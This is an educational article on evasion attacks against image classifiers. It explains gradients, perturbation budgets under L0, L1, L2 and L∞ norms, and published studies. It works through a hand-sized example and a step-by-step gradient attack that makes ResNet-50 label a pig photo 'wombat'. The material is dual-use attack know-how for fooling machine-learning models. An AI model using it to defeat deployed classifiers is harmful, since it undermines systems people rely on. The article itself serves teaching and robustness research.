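# Evasion attacks on image classifiers: how changing the most influential pixels causes misidentification

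## What an evasion attack is

An evasion attack makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output by altering its input, without changing the model. An image classifier is a program that labels the object in a picture. To attack one, the attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values until the classifier gives it a different label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change added to the original is called the perturbation, written δ. In the best-known cases, the perturbation is so small that a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

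*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2e2025, defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a model already in use. The change doesn't have to be small or clever. The taxonomy includes people who wore masks and wigs to get past a face recognition service. In another case it describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which phishers had made by cropping, masking and blurring. Most research concerns more calculated attacks, in which the attacker works out which input values most affect the output and changes them in the direction that pushes the model toward an error.

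### How an image classifier works

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. Each colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. These are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. Many classifiers take pictures 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, which gives 50,176 pixels and 150,528 input values.

The classifier is a long formula that takes in those values and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, have 1,000 classes and so 1,000 logits. The formula also contains parameters, often many millions, whose values come from training.

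Logits can be any size, including negative, so a last step called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are three classes, with logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The margin is the logit of the original class minus that of a rival. Here the margin against the second class is 2, and if it falls below zero, the second class becomes more probable than the original.

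The exponential also makes a high probability look safer than it is. With two classes, a logit margin of about 7 is enough for a probability of 99.9%. An attacker has to remove that margin to change the classification, and the probability alone doesn't show how hard that is.

Training needs a single number for how badly the classifier did on a picture, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the first class in the example is correct, the loss is 0.17. If the third is correct, it is 3.17. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write training as

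minimise over θ: loss(θ, x, y)

where θ stands for the parameters, x for the picture and y for its correct label. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent. A computer takes a small batch of labelled pictures, calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall as each parameter changes, moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch.

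### The same calculation turned on the image

An evasion attack runs this exercise in reverse. The parameters stay fixed and the picture moves, and the attacker wants the loss to go up. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, the problem becomes

maximise over δ in Δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y)

where Δ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. The calculus that gives a trainer the effect of each parameter on the loss gives an attacker the effect of each of the 150,528 input values. It is also a far smaller job than training, since it involves one picture and not a million.

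*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, demonstrates an evasion attack on a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at the university. MobileNetV2, a small and common classifier, gave "castle" 85.8%, "palace" 3.17% and "monastery" 2.4%, which is sensible because it has no class for universities. Lohn's attack program then made a series of small changes to the photograph, with a limit on how much any one pixel value could change. The altered photograph looks identical to the original to a person, but the classifier gave "triceratops" 99.9%, and the runners-up, "barrow" and "sundial", 0.005% each.

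By the formulas above, the loss for "castle" rose from 0.15 to roughly 9.9 or more. Each version of the attack took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second, and Lohn made many of them in an afternoon. The attack was this easy because Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier to work on.

### What an evasion attack is not

Data poisoning also makes models give wrong answers, but the attacker acts earlier, tampering with the training data so that the model learns bad parameters. An evasion attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and looks for inputs on which the model already fails. Poisoning can require little access. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. A backdoor attack combines poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a pattern during training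 and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. Vassilev and colleagues note that only this kind of attack needs control of both training and test data.

The perturbation often looks like noise when magnified, but its effect depends on the direction of the change, and a random direction is almost never harmful. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with a small network trained on handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.54% of ordinary test digits and none of its training digits. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, still caused no errors on the training digits. Perturbations calculated for that network, with an average size of only 0.065, made it misclassify every training digit. Even when noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the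 digits hardly readable to a person, the network classified 51% of them correctly.

The 1.54% is the rate of ordinary errors, which are mistakes on pictures that nobody has altered. The usual accuracy figure counts these errors but does not measure how well the classifier withstands an opponent who looks for mistakes. Mądry and colleagues argue that this is unsurprising, because standard training minimises the average loss over pictures like those in the training set and does not account for anyone choosing a picture to make the loss large.

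People often confuse adversarial examples with "fooling images", which are closely related but have no original image and no correct label. A fooling image therefore has no object for the classifier to misidentify and no perturbation to measure. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made fooling images by repeatedly mutating random images and keeping those that a classifier scored highest for some class. For handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked like static but that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. When the mutations acted on individual pixels, the median confidence after 20,000 rounds was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. When the images came from a small pattern-generating network, which favours symmetry and repetition, the median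 reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

Such images may not look entirely meaningless to people. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of them to 200 people along with two labels, the classifier's own and one drawn at random from the other images. People picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Most participants also beat chance with the static-like images. This suggests that the images share some feature with the class, such as a colour or texture. It does not show that people would see a bagel where the classifier reports one, because choosing between two labels is much easier than naming an image without any options.

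### Goal, knowledge and permitted change

A claim that an attack "works" means little without knowing what the attacker was trying to do and with what. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and the NIST taxonomy classifies attacks in much the same way.

The attacker's goal is either untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong class beforehand, as with Lohn's triceratops. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attacker can push towards whichever of the 999 wrong classes is closest, while a targeted attacker has to raise one particular class's score above all the others. Crossing the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer switches from one class to another, is enough to cause a mistake.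 But Biggio and colleagues, who worked with two-class detectors of malicious files, point out that a defender can stop an attack that only just crosses by shifting the detection threshold slightly, so they had their attacker aim for the most confident mistake it could achieve.

Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In practice, the calculation on an image requires only the architecture and the trained parameters, and Lohn needed nothing more. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker might have the architecture but not the parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, but researchers make it because it tests a system against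 the strongest attacker it could face.

An attacker's knowledge of the classifier also affects how hard each goal is to achieve. Lohn expected that other classifiers of unknown design would have a good chance of misidentifying the altered image of Healy Hall too, but that getting them to label it "triceratops" in particular would be harder.

An evasion attack has to limit how much the attacker can change the image. An attacker free to alter everything could replace the picture of the castle with one of a triceratops, and a classifier that answered "triceratops" would be right. The attacker therefore gets a budget, written ε, which is the largest perturbation allowed under a stated measure of size. Lohn's measure is the largest change to any single value. Other measures count how many values change or add up the changes, and some researchers allow small rotations and shifts of the whole picture.

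All of these are numerical approximations of the real requirement, that the picture still shows the same object. Outside images, the limits often come from the kind of data being changed. For instance, someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content to the file but cannot safely delete any.

### From spam filters to photographs

Research on evasion attacks began with email. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer knows everything about the filter and looks for the easiest set of changes that gets a message through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought that assumption of full knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and learns the rest by sending test messages. For a filter that adds up weighted features, where each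 feature can take any value, they showed that the easiest evasion changes only the feature with the most weight relative to how hard it is to change. This attack already targets the most influential input, but in such a filter each input's influence is fixed. In a neural network it varies from one picture to the next, so the attacker has to calculate it for each picture, and often recalculate it as the picture is altered. Biggio and colleagues did this in 2013 by following the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input value. They evaded both neural networks and older kinds of classifier on PDF malware, and used handwritten digits to make the effect visible. Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues independently brought the problem to large image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They made hard-to-see changes to photographs that AlexNet, the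 network whose success in 2012 had set off the boom in deep learning, classified correctly, and AlexNet labelled the altered versions "ostrich".

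## Finding the pixels that matter and limiting the change

The influence of an input value is the rate at which an output changes as that value changes, while the rest of the picture stays the same. For an output f and the i-th input value xᵢ, it is the partial derivative

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The output can be the loss, the logit of one class or the margin between two classes, and the same input value can affect each of them differently. The list of all the gᵢ is the input gradient, g. For a small perturbation δ, the effects of the separate changes nearly add up:

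f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

If gᵢ is 3, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. If gᵢ is negative, the attacker has to lower xᵢ to raise the output.

A pixel's influence on the output can be quite different after even a small change to the picture. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* with a network that has only two inputs. They trained it to output 1 if both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 took the output from 0.11 to 0.95, although the right answer was still 0. Where either input was close to 0, small changes had little effect.

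### Calculating the gradient

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To classify a picture, a computer runs it through the layers in order and stores the numbers that each one produces. Backpropagation then works from the output back to the picture. It begins with the last layer and calculates how fast the output changes with each number that enters it. For earlier layers it uses the chain rule. If a number a affects the output only through the numbers b₁, b₂ and so on in the next layer, then

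∂f/∂a = Σⱼ (∂f/∂bⱼ)(∂bⱼ/∂a)

For each product, the computer already has the first rate from the layer it has just finished, and it gets the second from the current layer's formula. When it reaches the picture, it has one rate for each of the 150,528 input values. One backward pass is enough because f is a single number. Gradient attacks therefore take little computation. For example, the main attack developed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) needs one forward and one backward pass per step.

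The Jacobian is a table of the gradients of all the class logits, with a row for each class and a column for each input value. For an ImageNet classifier it has about 150 million entries, and backpropagation needs a separate pass for each of the 1,000 rows. Papernot and colleagues instead compute the Jacobian by carrying derivatives forward from the input.

The Jacobian lets an attacker distinguish input values that raise only the target class's logit from those that raise all the logits by the same amount. Changing the second kind is useless because it leaves the differences between logits unchanged. An attacker with only one target class doesn't need the whole Jacobian. One backward pass gives the gradient of the margin, which is the original class's row of the Jacobian minus the target class's row.

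Someone who can't see inside the model can estimate influence by changing one input value and watching the output. This is the finite-difference estimate:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small amount and eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The estimate takes two runs of the classifier per input value, or 301,056 runs for the gradient of one picture. It also requires numerical scores, since changing a single value rarely changes the label. If h is large, the estimate averages over a range where the influence may vary. If h is very small, rounding can hide the effect.

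### Influence, explanations and what matters to people

Tools for explaining a classifier's answer often draw a saliency map, in which the brightest spots mark the pixels that supposedly counted most. The simplest kind, as defined in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020), is the input gradient of the winning class's logit, so it does show influence. Other kinds alter the gradient to produce a cleaner map. Guided backpropagation keeps only the paths through the network that raise the class score, and SmoothGrad combines the gradients of several noisy copies of the picture. A pixel that is bright on one of these altered maps may have little influence on the output for the original picture.

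Even a plain gradient map leaves out information an attacker needs. It covers the winning class but no rival, so it can't show when changing an input value would raise both logits equally and leave the margin between them unchanged. Many maps also merge a pixel's three colour values into one number, but an attacker has to know which way to move each value. A gradient that keeps its signs can still guide an attack. Mangla and colleagues moved every input value a small step against the gradient of the correct class's logit, and this lowered the accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

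A map drawn after an attack can mislead in another way. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared guided-backpropagation maps before and after two kinds of attack. When the attack had changed only a few pixels, the new map was bright around them. When it had changed every pixel slightly, the bright area spread out around the object. Their evidence is a visual comparison of examples, but it suggests that a pixel's brightness in the new map may be a result of the attack, not the reason the attacker chose that pixel.

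Only experiments on people can show which pixels matter to a person. Someone may recognise a cat by its eyes while the classifier's margin is more sensitive to pixel values in the background.

### Cases that test the definition

A confident classifier can have almost no loss gradient and still be easy to fool. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

∇loss = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

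where y is the correct class, the sum runs over the other classes, and ∇ stands for the input gradient. When p_y is close to 100%, every factor in front of a logit's gradient is close to zero. With two classes, the loss gradient has the same direction as the gradient that lowers the margin, multiplied by 1 − p_y. At 99.9% confidence it is a thousandth of the size.

An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient can still work when the gradient shrinks, but not when the computer rounds the entries to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model where this happened to almost every entry, and a standard attack failed. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's answers, made the attack far more effective. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the gradient of a loss based on the softmax output. It averaged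 about a millionth near the original picture and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. The usual remedy is to measure influence on the logits or the margin instead.

Pixels that matter only in combination are harder to find. Papernot and colleagues look for pixels that raise the target's score and lower the combined score of the other classes. In their example, one pixel has a rate of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the others, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Neither meets both conditions alone, because the first slightly raises the other classes' score and the second lowers the target's. Together their rates are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair meets both.

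In that example the rates add up, so the gradient contains all the information needed and only the test for single pixels was too strict. In their two-input network, however, neither input has much influence when both are 0, but raising both to 1 changes the answer. Measuring each input's influence separately cannot reveal this. Checking every pair is possible for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, which has 306,936 pairs, but an image with 150,528 input values has about 11.3 billion. Most attacks instead take a small step and recalculate the gradient, which picks up the second input's influence once the first has changed.

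A pixel already at full brightness may have a large positive influence that the attacker cannot use. What counts is the influence multiplied by the room to move. If the attacker wants to raise f, the room is

rᵢ = 1 − xᵢ if gᵢ is positive, and rᵢ = xᵢ if gᵢ is negative

so a value of 1 with a negative gᵢ has the whole range available. Papernot and colleagues drop a pixel from the search once their attack has pushed it to 0 or 1. Carlini and Wagner describe a related trap. If the attack's formula cuts off anything above 1, a value that has gone well past the limit gets a gradient of zero, and the attack can't detect that lowering it would help. They avoid this by writing each new input value as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 whatever wᵢ is.

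### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Four measures are in common use:

- L∞, the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|
- L2, the straight-line length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)
- L1, the sum of the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ|
- L0, the number of entries changed: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of i for which δᵢ ≠ 0

L2 and L1 are cases of a general formula, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which approaches L∞ as p grows. L0 doesn't fit this pattern, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size unchanged. Carlini and Wagner measure L0 by counting changed pixels, so a pixel with all three colours changed counts once, while other researchers count changed input values, so the same pixel counts three times. An L0 figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

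Budgets under different measures allow very different changes. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives typical budgets of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74 and an L1 size of 96, far over the other two budgets. The L1 budget is enough to move 12 values across their entire range, each 32 times as far as the L∞ budget allows.

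A model that resists attacks limited by one measure of change may not resist those limited by another. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand L∞ attacks kept 50.7% accuracy under L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03 and 57.3% under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, but only 16.0% under L1 attacks with a budget of 12.

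Ordinary image files also limit the change, since they store each value in 8 bits. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value can move only in steps of 1/255, so if the L∞ budget is smaller than one step, the only valid file is the original. Most attacks treat values as continuous during the search and round the result at the end. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely matters with a budget of 0.1 but can undo the much smaller perturbations that their own methods find. When it does, they restore the attack by adjusting one value at a time. Even with this limit, they fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each value.

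### Two versions of the attacker's problem

In the first version, the attacker maximises the loss within a fixed budget:

maximise loss(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

In the second, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the classifier answering t for x + δ, and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

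where t is the target class, or any wrong class if the attack is untargeted.

The fixed-budget version tests whether each picture can be misclassified within the budget, and the share of pictures that stay correctly classified is the robust accuracy at that budget. The smallest-change version finds a distance for each picture, and these distances give the robust accuracy at every budget, but it is usually harder to solve. The classifier's answer jumps from one class to another, so the misclassification condition has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replace this condition with a smooth penalty that falls to zero once the classifier chooses the target class, and then search for the right weight for the penalty.

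A smallest-change attack stops just past the decision boundary, so slight rounding can move the image back across it. A fixed-budget attack continues past the boundary and often causes a confident mistake. But a higher loss doesn't guarantee a mistake, because with many classes the correct one can lose much of its probability and still rank first. Using the margin avoids this problem, since it is negative exactly when another class scores higher than the correct one.

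### The best step under each measure

The attacker wants to raise some quantity f, such as the loss or a rival class's logit minus the original class's. By the approximation at the start of this section, a small perturbation δ raises f by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ. Ignoring for now the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, the best step is the δ that makes this sum as large as the budget allows.

Under L∞, each entry has its own allowance of ε, and using it on one entry takes nothing from the others. Each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. So the best step is

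δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ)

and the gain is ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. A value with a tiny influence moves as far as one with a huge influence.

Under L2, the entries share the budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ can't exceed ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and the two are equal only when δ points along g. The best step is

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

with a gain of ε‖g‖₂. Every value with some influence moves, in proportion to it.

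Under an L1 limit, a unit of change counts the same at every entry, and it produces the largest gain at the entry with the largest |gᵢ|. The attacker therefore puts the entire change of ε into that entry, for a gain of ε maxᵢ |gᵢ|.

An L0 limit restricts only how many entries change, so the gain would have no upper bound without limits on the pixel values. With those limits, an entry can contribute at most |gᵢ|rᵢ, where gᵢ is its gradient and rᵢ is the furthest it can move in the direction that increases the gain. The best step picks the k entries with the largest products and moves each as far as it can go. If L0 counts pixels, the attacker adds up the products for each pixel's three colours and picks the k pixels with the largest totals. These moves are often large, so the original gradient may be a poor guide to their effect.

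The limits of 0 and 1 also change the best L1 step. An ε of 12 can't all go into one value, because a value can move by at most 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein prove that the best step moves the most influential entry as far as its limit allows, then the next, until the total change reaches ε. For pictures with random values, they calculate that this takes somewhat more than 2ε entries, because each can move by half the range on average. They also found that earlier L1 attacks, which handled these limits only approximately, had made models look more robust than they were.

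"Change the most influential pixels" is true under L1, and under L0 if influence takes account of how far each value can move. It is false under L∞, where only the signs of the gradient matter, and half true under L2. For any p greater than 1, the size of each change is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). This power is 1 at p = 2 and 2 at p = 1.5, so at p = 1.5 a value with three times the influence moves nine times as far. As p approaches 1, the change is concentrated in the value with the largest |gᵢ|, and as p grows, the changes become equal in size.

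All of this depends on the linear approximation. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the L∞ and L2 steps achieve the best possible result to within an error of order ε², so halving a small budget cuts the error to about a quarter. The approximation also connects the two versions of the attacker's problem. If the margin is m and the gain per unit of budget is G, the smallest perturbation that removes the margin has a size of about m/G and differs from the fixed-budget step only in length.

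### What people notice

Keeping within a budget does not reliably ensure that people still see the same object, or that they see no change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which changes many input values greatly but is hardly noticeable. Small perturbations can also remove an edge that people need to recognise the object. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows that under L0, L1 and L2, a handwritten digit can be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. L∞ does better in this case because turning a 7 into a 9 requires changing at least one pixel by nearly its whole range.

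Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the measures in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat and increased a perturbation until they could just notice it. The analysis covered the 42 people who passed attention checks. If a measure matched perception, all the just-noticeable perturbations of a photograph would have the same size under it. In one comparison, two perturbations each changed the red values of 288 pixels by equal amounts, so at any given strength they had the same size for every p. On the cat, people noticed the change at a median of 37 steps out of 255 when the pixels were around the eyes and 62 when they were scattered, which is evidence against every value of p. The best fit overall was p = 3, which attackers seldom use, and even under that measure the sizes of just-noticeable perturbations varied a good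 deal. The experiment covered only three photographs, and participants could go back to the original, which someone inspecting a suspicious picture usually can't do.

A distance calculated from a network's internal activations may work better. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), one based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how visible people found several kinds of attack. But Sen and colleagues had no success with one based on the last hidden layer of Inception v3, so the choice of network and layers may matter.

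Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓₚ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of p between 1 and 2 on nine networks and four sets of pictures. To compare the measures fairly, they set each budget so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its normal level. They then measured how concentrated each perturbation was in a few values and how smoothly it varied across the picture. The best compromise between the two was usually at a p of 1.3 to 1.5. Perturbations were most concentrated near 1.3, although the best-step argument would suggest 1. Part of the reason is that the researchers had to use a different attack program at exactly 1, so the result reflects the programs as well as the measures. They did not test the attacks on people, so their results are not evidence that attacks in the 1.3 to 1.5 range are harder to see. Nor do they contradict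 the p = 3 of Sen and colleagues, who studied a different question, which measure best predicts what people notice.

Two perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes a user study in which ten people saw 40 pictures, all altered, from four attack methods with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that half the pictures were altered and asked them to pick out those 20. They picked 84% of the pictures from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose exactly half, these figures rank the methods but don't measure how often people would notice the changes unprompted. In a separate test that mixed altered and clean pictures, people identified 42% of one method's pictures as altered at a budget of 16/255, and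 27.4% at 8/255.

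## A worked example: making a mountain peak and a pig read as an airliner

The following classifier is invented, and it is small enough to attack by hand. It takes grey pictures of six pixels, each with a single value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and it has two classes, "peak" and "airliner". Its margin, the "peak" logit minus the "airliner" logit, is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

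m = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + b

The constant b is −1.1. The picture under attack shows a mountain peak, and each pixel adds its value times its weight to the margin:

| Pixel | Value (x) | Weight (w) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The contributions add up to 2, so the margin m is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. With two classes, the softmax gives "peak" a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−m)), which is 71% here.

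In a classifier this simple, each pixel's influence on the margin equals its weight and is the same for every picture. Lowering pixel 1 by 0.1 reduces the margin by 0.4, while raising pixel 6 by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.05.

### Three ways to reach the boundary

The attacker needs to remove a margin of 0.9. For each measure, the best step derived in the previous section gives the smallest change that does this.

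If every pixel moves by the same amount in its harmful direction, the margin falls by that amount times the sum of the absolute weights. The sum is 9, so a change of 0.9/9 = 0.1 per pixel is enough to bring the margin to zero. This is the smallest change under L∞ that does so.

Under L2, the perturbation has to be proportional to the weights. The length of w is √22.5, or about 4.74, so the perturbation must have a length of 0.9/4.74, or about 0.19. This gives δ = −0.04w.

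An attacker who wants to change only one pixel should choose pixel 1 and lower it by 0.9/4 = 0.225, from 0.8 to 0.575. That is the smallest perturbation under both L0 and L1.

| Attack | Changes to pixels 1 to 6 | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount everywhere | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.6 | 6 |
| In proportion to weight | −0.16, +0.08, −0.04, +0.04, −0.02, +0.02 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 6 |
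| Pixel 1 alone | −0.225, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 1 |

All three attacks bring the margin to exactly zero, where the two classes tie at 50%, and any further change in the same direction makes the classifier answer "airliner". Pixel 1, the most influential, accounts for 44% of the fall in the margin in the first attack, 71% in the second and all of it in the third.

No other pixel could change the classification alone. Pixel 2 has the next largest weight, but its value is already 0.6, so it can rise by only 0.4 and take 0.8 off the margin. Pixels 3 and 4 have equal influence, but pixel 3 can fall by only 0.5 while pixel 4 can rise by 0.6, which makes pixel 4 slightly more useful to an attacker willing to make large changes. Without pixel 1, the attacker would need to change at least two pixels. The most effective pair would be 2 and 4, which can take up to 1.4 off the margin.

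### A larger budget, and changes in random directions

Doubling the L∞ budget to 0.2 takes the attack well past the boundary. The picture becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7), and the margin falls by 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, from 0.9 to −0.9. The probability of "airliner" is now 71%, the same as that of "peak" before the attack.

Without a limit on the size of the changes, the attacker could make every pixel fully black or white. The picture would be (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), with a margin of −4.6 and a 99% probability for "airliner", but it would no longer show the peak.

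Random changes of the same size succeed much less often. If each pixel still moves by 0.2 but a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down, only 14 of the 64 possible patterns produce "airliner". Pixel 1 goes down in all 14. If it goes up, it adds 0.8 to the margin, and the other five pixels together can remove at most 1.0, so the margin is at least 0.7. Even when pixel 1 goes down, 18 of the 32 patterns fail because too many of the other pixels move the wrong way.

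A success rate of 14 in 64 is still far higher than random noise achieves on real pictures, where thousands of small effects largely cancel out.

Zhang (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, trained a real weighted-sum classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with one weight for each of 784 pixels. It misclassified only two test digits. Zhang then changed every pixel's value by 0.2 according to the sign of its weight, and the classifier made roughly 900 times as many mistakes. Because the weights are the same for every image, Zhang could use the same pattern of changes for every 0 and its negative for every 1. The pattern looked a little like a white 0 on top of a black 1. The changes were visible, but Zhang did not think they would fool a person.

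### From "hog" to "wombat"

Against a deep network, the attacker recalculates the gradient after each step. A well-known example is the attack on a photograph of a pig in Mądry and Kolter's 2018 NeurIPS tutorial, also titled *Adversarial Robustness*. Zhang's slides reproduce the tutorial's code.

The target is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's class for pigs is "hog", and the network gave the photograph a 99.6% probability of belonging to it. The attack can change each pixel value by at most 2/255, or about 0.0078 (an L∞ limit). In an ordinary image file, a value of 150 could become anything from 148 to 152.

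ResNet-50 takes rescaled input, so the program first subtracts an average from each colour value and divides the result by a standard deviation of about 0.23. The tutorial's code treats this step as the first layer of the network and adds the perturbation to the original pixel values. If it applied the same limit after rescaling, it would allow changes of only about 0.0018 in the original picture. Those changes are less than half of one 8-bit level, so saving the picture as an ordinary file would erase them.

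The attack starts with δ at zero and goes through the same four operations at each step:

1. Run the network on x + δ and calculate the cross-entropy loss for "hog".
2. Use backpropagation to find the gradient g of that loss with respect to δ.
3. Add 0.1 × g to δ.
4. Clip δ, which means resetting any entry above 2/255 to 2/255 and any entry below −2/255 to −2/255.

The code doesn't keep x + δ between 0 and 1, so a pure white pixel can end up slightly above 1. Saving the picture as a file would cut off the excess.

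After 30 steps, ResNet-50 classified the pig as a wombat. Zhang thought the altered photograph looked extremely similar to the original. *Introduction to adversarial robustness* is an online lesson that reruns the attack and reports the loss as it proceeds. The probability of "hog", p, is calculated from the loss. The last column is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which compares the "hog" logit with the other 999 classes combined.

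| Steps taken | Loss | Probability of "hog" | "Hog" against all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0039 | 99.6% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.0069 | 99.3% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 98.4% | 4.1 |
| 15 | 0.080 | 92.3% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 0.0007% | −11.9 |
| 25 | 14.0 | 0.00009% | −14.0 |
| 29 | 13.5 | 0.00014% | −13.5 |

The loss barely moves for the first 15 steps, then jumps from 0.08 to about 12 within five steps. Someone who stopped the attack after ten steps would have seen the classifier still assign 98% probability to the right answer and might have concluded that the picture was safe.

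The last column shows the attack's progress better than the loss does. The lead of "hog" shrank from the start, by 0.6 in the first five steps, 0.8 in the next five and 1.7 in the five after that. The loss barely reflected this because it is almost flat when the probability of the correct class is close to 100%.

The attack sped up because the size of the loss gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of "hog". At the start, 1 − p was 0.0039, so the steps were tiny. By step 15 it was 0.077, and the same influence on the logits produced a step 20 times as long. Longer steps lowered p faster, which made the next steps longer still. Once p was near 0, the steps could be another 13 times as long.

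The steps may have been too large by the end. The loss was slightly lower after 29 steps than after 25, probably because many values were overshooting and hitting the limits on either side. This didn't change the outcome, since the network assigned "wombat" a probability of 99.99%.

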